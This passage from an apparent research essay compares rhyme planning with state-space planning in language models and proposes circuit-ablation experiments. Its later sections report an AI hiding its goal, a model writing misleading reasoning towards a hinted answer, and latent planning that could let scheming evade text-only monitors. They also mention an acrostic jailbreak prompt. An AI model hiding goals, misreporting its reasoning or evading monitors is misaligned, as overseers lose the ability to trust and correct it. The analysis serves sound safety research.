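Other results in the paper suggest that some skills don't rely on the shared format. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, although no numbers were active in that format. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing them changed the answer. So a model can use the same information one way for a routine task and another way to answer questions about it. A model that had practised block puzzles heavily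 might also track the blocks outside the shared format.

### An experiment that could decide the question

No published study seems to have measured both rhyme planning and state-space planning inside the same model. The claim that the two use unrelated mechanisms is therefore an extrapolation from studies of articles, answers and rhymes to a kind of task those studies did not include. It has much less support than the claim that the tasks require different computations.

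The two lines of research have used some of the same models. *Where's the Plan?* and the star-graph study both used Qwen3 32B, and Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen3 8B, as did Xu and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues did not trace circuits in these models, and they fine-tuned them for their main results. Nobody has tested whether the parts of a model that carry a rhyme also help it find a path.

Gemma-3-27B would suit a direct test because its weights are public and researchers already know part of its rhyme circuit. In *Where's the Plan?*, changing only what five attention heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced a new rhyme in 57% of samples, nearly as often as replacing all the activations at the line break in the best layer. Disabling those heads might still do little harm to the model's rhyming, because it can also read the rhyme word directly. The experiment would first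 have to find the heads that read the rhyme from either the rhyme word or the line break while the model writes the second line.

The block puzzles would need pairs of prompts with the same starting arrangement but different goals. Suppose C is on A, and B is on the table. If the goal is A on B and B on C, the shortest plan starts by lifting C. If the goal is B on C and C on A, it starts by lifting B. The model would have to name the first action without written reasoning. By copying activations between the two runs, researchers could find the parts of the model through which the goal affects the first action, as they did for rhymes. Star graphs could be another state-space task, since even Qwen 3 8B can solve those of depth 3 above chance without fine-tuning.

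With a circuit for each task, researchers could damage one at a time and test both tasks. For circuit X and task Y, the effect would be

D(X, Y) = (drop in Y after damaging X) − (drop in Y after random damage of the same size).

If rhyming and block-stacking use separate mechanisms, damaging either circuit should greatly impair its own task and barely affect the other. If they depend on one ability, damaging either circuit should greatly impair both tasks. Damaging the rhyme circuit might also harm both tasks while damaging the block-stacking circuit harms only block-stacking. In that case, block-stacking would use the mechanism that holds a target in rhyming, along with others for tracking states. This result would fit a moderate version of the search-only view, in which rhyme planning is a component of planning but not an example of it.

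The undamaged model should get both tasks right about equally often, since almost any damage will hurt its performance on a task it can barely do. The experiment also needs control tasks that separate planning from the abilities it relies on. Naming a word that rhymes with "night" requires knowing how words sound but not preparing a rhyme in advance, and describing the blocks after a list of actions requires tracking them but not choosing the actions. A translation task would show whether the damage had affected a general resource like the shared format in Claude. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models represent coming events in stories, also lists selectivity among the open questions about such interventions.

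Researchers would need a separate test to see whether training on one task improves performance on the other. They could fine-tune one copy of the model on couplets, another on block puzzles and a third on unrelated text, then test all three on both tasks. Repeating the whole experiment on the smaller Gemma-3 models would show whether the two abilities appear together as models get larger.

Researchers should also run the puzzles with written reasoning allowed, because the best results on competition tasks depend on it. In the Claude study, the damage reduced performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its working. If the same happened with block puzzles, a model might need the shared machinery only within each step and use its written reasoning to connect the steps.

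## How the double meaning of "planning" distorts claims about models

Nobody has established that rhyming and block-stacking depend on the same ability, but people often use evidence about one to make claims about the other. Perrigo's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that people "don't really have productive language for talking about these problems". Olah thinks they want to ask about the mechanism that produces a given behaviour. Because "planning" can refer to either task, it is easy to answer that question about one with evidence about the other.

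### From a rhyme to a long-range plan

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025), a summary for general readers published alongside the Haiku study, states that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The summary makes clear that the evidence comes from poetry, but "rabbit" is only the seventh word of its line. The summary also calls the result powerful evidence that models "may think on much longer horizons" than one word. Seven words is longer than one, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean a much longer horizon than seven.

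Some press coverage was more precise than Anthropic was. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* limits the claim to poetry in its headline and to "several words in advance" in its text. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, wrote of "some longer-range planning" on certain kinds of tasks. VentureBeat used the more dramatic subheading "Claude's hidden planning" and quoted Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that this kind of planning is "probably happening all over the place".

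A reader on the forum LessWrong inferred more from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. In a comment recommending the post, the reader wrote that planning ahead suggests "a much more typical, and potentially agentic mind". The reader was responding to the weak argument that a program that only predicts the next word can't be very dangerous. The couplet is a good reply to it, because Haiku's choice of words depended on a word it had not yet written. But an agent chooses actions for their effects on its situation, and the couplet experiment tested only how one word affects others in a line of verse.

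Olah used more modest language. In a comment that another reader copied into the same discussion, he explained that Claude has to anticipate "astronomer" to write "an" before it, and called this "very, very small scale planning".

Later experiments also give reason to doubt that all language models plan rhymes. Nainani and colleagues found that a small Google model improvised the carrot couplet. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked in other open models for a rhyme plan at the line break, where Haiku forms its plan, and found none in seven experimental settings and 8,640 lines of verse. Changing the activations there almost completely determined the next token, but the effect disappeared before the end of the line. The researchers estimated that Haiku was 100 to 1,000 times the size of their models, so planning might still appear in larger models. Their transcoders might also have missed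 a plan.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that, in some couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a line's last word before writing the line, and that this word influenced the words leading up to it. This is not evidence that Haiku can plan a project or pursue a strategy.

### From failed puzzles to no look-ahead and no risk

Other claims deny that language models can plan. In October 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity "complete B.S." According to TechSpot, he said that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

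LeCun was making a more specific point about priorities, and he was not citing block-stacking scores. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes his view that researchers need at least a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before working urgently on controlling systems much smarter than people. On this reading, the lack of planning is one reason to think that such systems are far off. But his view is easily simplified into the argument that a system that can't plan can't be dangerous, which the low PlanBench scores of the time seem to support.

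Those scores show that ordinary models often failed to produce a valid plan. They can't rule out that the models looked ahead internally, because PlanBench checks finished plans, not activations. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same month as LeCun's remarks, and researchers later found that it prepared rhyme words in advance.

The scores are also weak evidence about risk, since some harms require no planning by the model. Anthropic describes a prompt that led Claude to spell out "BOMB" from the first letters of four words and then start giving bomb-making instructions before it refused. The user had supplied the aim, and the model only had to continue the text.

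Other software can also make up for a model's weakness at planning, so a system can solve most problems even when its language model would usually fail alone. In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model proposes plans and a separate program checks them, and the system returns only plans that pass. Valmeekam and colleagues report that earlier tests of this approach reached 82% on a subset of their Blocksworld problems and 70% on delivery problems.

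Given the low scores, an ordinary model from 2024, working alone, would probably have struggled to carry out a harmful scheme that required a long and unfamiliar plan. That conclusion applies to those models, not to AI in general.

### From 2024 scores to today's models

Valmeekam and colleagues gave one section of their September 2024 paper the heading "State-of-the-Art LLMs Still Can't Plan". The heading fairly described the ordinary models' scores at the time. But it has no date, so a reader in 2026 could take "state-of-the-art" to mean current models.

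The term "LLM" causes further confusion. Valmeekam and colleagues use it for ordinary language models and call o1 a "Large Reasoning Model", because they consider it fundamentally different. Under this definition, "LLMs can't plan" could remain true even if newer models plan well, as long as those models count as reasoning models. Many other writers call both kinds large language models, so they would read the sentence as a claim that also covers GPT-5.

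The two categories also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, solved 56.6% of the standard Blocksworld problems, fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model. On the disguised version, o1-mini solved 19.1% and Llama solved 0.8%. So even in September 2024, whether reasoning models planned better than ordinary ones depended on the model and the test.

General claims about planning can become outdated within months. Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion that language models fail to plan reliably held only from March to November 2025. LeCun made his remarks a month after o1-preview solved nearly all of the small Blocksworld problems, although he may have meant planning in the physical world, which those problems don't test.

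The older results are still valid for the models and conditions tested. Ordinary models did badly on PlanBench in 2024, but by 2026 the best models, with written reasoning, were about level with the best classical planner on one set of competition tasks.

### From a solved puzzle to hidden search

When a model solves a hard planning problem, people may assume that it searched for the answer. In a footnote, Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that o1 may be "an RL-trained system in the same vein as AlphaGo", a Go-playing program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. In o1, the "moves" would be pieces of written reasoning, which the system would generate and evaluate before choosing among them.

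The researchers label this as speculation, and OpenAI had published few details that could confirm it. The high score of o1-preview doesn't confirm it either, because a solver can score well without ever comparing two plans, by putting every block on the table before building.

On the disguised problems, o1-preview used more reasoning tokens when the shortest plan was longer, but this doesn't show that it searched systematically. Following a simple rule could produce the same pattern, because a longer plan takes more text to work through.

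"Hidden" is also ambiguous. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, but it was still text. If o1 compared plans in that text, OpenAI could in principle have read the comparison. A search within the activations would not appear in the text, and finding it would require experiments like those researchers have done on chess and Sokoban networks.

Lindsey and colleagues make a similar overstatement about rhymes. They write that Haiku was "considering multiple alternatives" for the end of its line, but their experiments show only that it had a second candidate available.

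The o1-preview results show only that the model solved nearly all of the small Blocksworld problems after producing reasoning that outside researchers could not read. It may have searched, followed a rule, or done some of each.

### Latent planning and scheming

One reason Hanna and Ameisen give for studying latent planning is the safety risk of scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals. They note that earlier researchers induced scheming in models and caught it by reading the models' written reasoning. If a model could plan a scheme entirely in its activations, someone who monitored only the text might miss it.

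For this to happen, the model would need a hidden goal, a way of achieving it that takes some planning, and the ability to do that planning without writing it down. Research on latent planning mostly concerns the last condition.

The path-finding results are the most relevant because they measure how many dependent steps a model can take in one forward pass. Xu and colleagues found a maximum of seven for GPT-5.4 on star graphs. They argue that if similar limits apply to other tasks, a model may have to be taught longer strategies explicitly or write out the steps, where a monitor could read them.

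This reassurance depends on how developers train their models. Xu and colleagues' small transformer could find longer paths in a single pass after they gradually removed the written steps from its training. Rewarding a large model for shorter reasoning might have a similar effect, and a monitor would then be unable to see some of the steps.

Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with model size, so the result may not hold for much larger models. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method would very likely overlook important computation in a safety audit, and that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

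Other findings have less bearing on this worry. In the rabbit couplet, an unwritten target guides the model's text, but only over a few words. Scores on PlanBench and the competition tasks measure whether a model can produce a valid plan, not whether it could conceal one. The Sokoban network represents routes dozens of moves long in its activations, but it learned to do so by playing only Sokoban.

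A model that can't plan a long scheme in one forward pass might still plan it in text, because it can read back its earlier results as it writes. A limit on planning in one forward pass therefore only limits how much a model can plan unseen.

Safety then depends on whether anyone reads the text and whether it reflects how the model reached its decision. In one example from the Haiku study, the model received a hard maths problem with a hint about the answer. Haiku worked backwards from the hinted answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it, but wrote this up as an ordinary calculation. The number it planned towards was already in the prompt, which suggests that a model can write misleading reasoning without being able to plan far ahead in its activations.

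Researchers may be able to monitor some activations as well as text. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* reported on the Jacobian lens, the method behind the "fight" and "light" couplet. Its headline continues "Then it caught the model scheming", and the article says the tool "reads Claude plotting blackmail before it types a single character". Anthropic describes the evidence more modestly, saying that each internal pattern corresponds to a word, and that when a pattern is active, Claude has that word "on its mind", whether or not Claude is writing it.

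A monitor could use such words as an early warning, so this work is directly relevant to the worry about scheming. But a set of active words wouldn't be enough to show that Claude had planned the blackmail in its activations. Researchers would also need evidence that it had worked out what to do and in what order.

### Planning for a word and preferring an outcome

Scheming also requires a goal, and "goal" is as ambiguous as "planning". Lindsey and colleagues write that models use representations of their goals to "select for goal-maximizing behavior". In the couplet, the goal is to end a line with "rabbit", whereas in discussions of scheming it is an outcome in the world that the model tends to bring about, such as avoiding shutdown.

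A model with a preference of this kind should pursue the same outcome in different situations and look for another route when one is blocked. But when the researchers suppressed or replaced "rabbit" in Haiku, the model wrote towards its new target and did not find another way to reach "rabbit".

The couplet doesn't show whether Haiku has preferences about the world, because it gave the model no choice between outcomes. A model with strong preferences could write the same line in the same way as a model with none. Block puzzles don't show this either, because the prompt states the goal. A correct plan shows only that the model can reach a goal someone else has set.

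A model can also have something like a goal without planning ahead. Lindsey and colleagues studied a variant of Claude trained to appease the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the variant answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features associated with reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables". A one-word answer leaves little room for planning towards a later word, but it can still reflect what a model has learned to pursue.

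Mentioning chocolate could, on its own, be a simple habit, and the researchers found that the model had learned to do it partly through other pathways. But the model also acted on biases that its training had never rewarded, such as adding a short rhyme about the task after writing a poem. Suppressing the same group of features lowered the probability of this extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The features were active whenever the model was conversing with a user, and the model tended not to reveal its goal when asked directly.

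This is much better evidence of a hidden goal than any result about rhyming or block-stacking. It came from looking for what influences the model's behaviour across many situations, and measuring how far ahead the model plans would not have revealed it.

### What a careful claim must state

A claim that a language model can or can't plan should include five details:

- **The goal.** It may be a word at the end of a line, an arrangement of blocks or an outcome in the world. The claim should also state whether the prompt supplied it.
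- **The number of dependent steps.** This depends on the method, and a plan with hundreds of actions may only repeat one simple rule.
- **Whether the model could reason in writing.** If it could, any limit on the amount matters too.
- **The model and the date.** "Language models" is too broad when models released a few months apart can differ tenfold in the number of tasks they solve.
- **Whether the evidence is causal.** Neither a correct plan nor a successful probe shows that a model uses a representation to plan.

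In 2026, for example, GPT-5.4 was tested on finding paths in star graphs. With three solved examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, it named the first node on the path to a given target more often than chance in some graphs with arms seven nodes long. This result is based only on the model's answers, so it doesn't show which method the model used.
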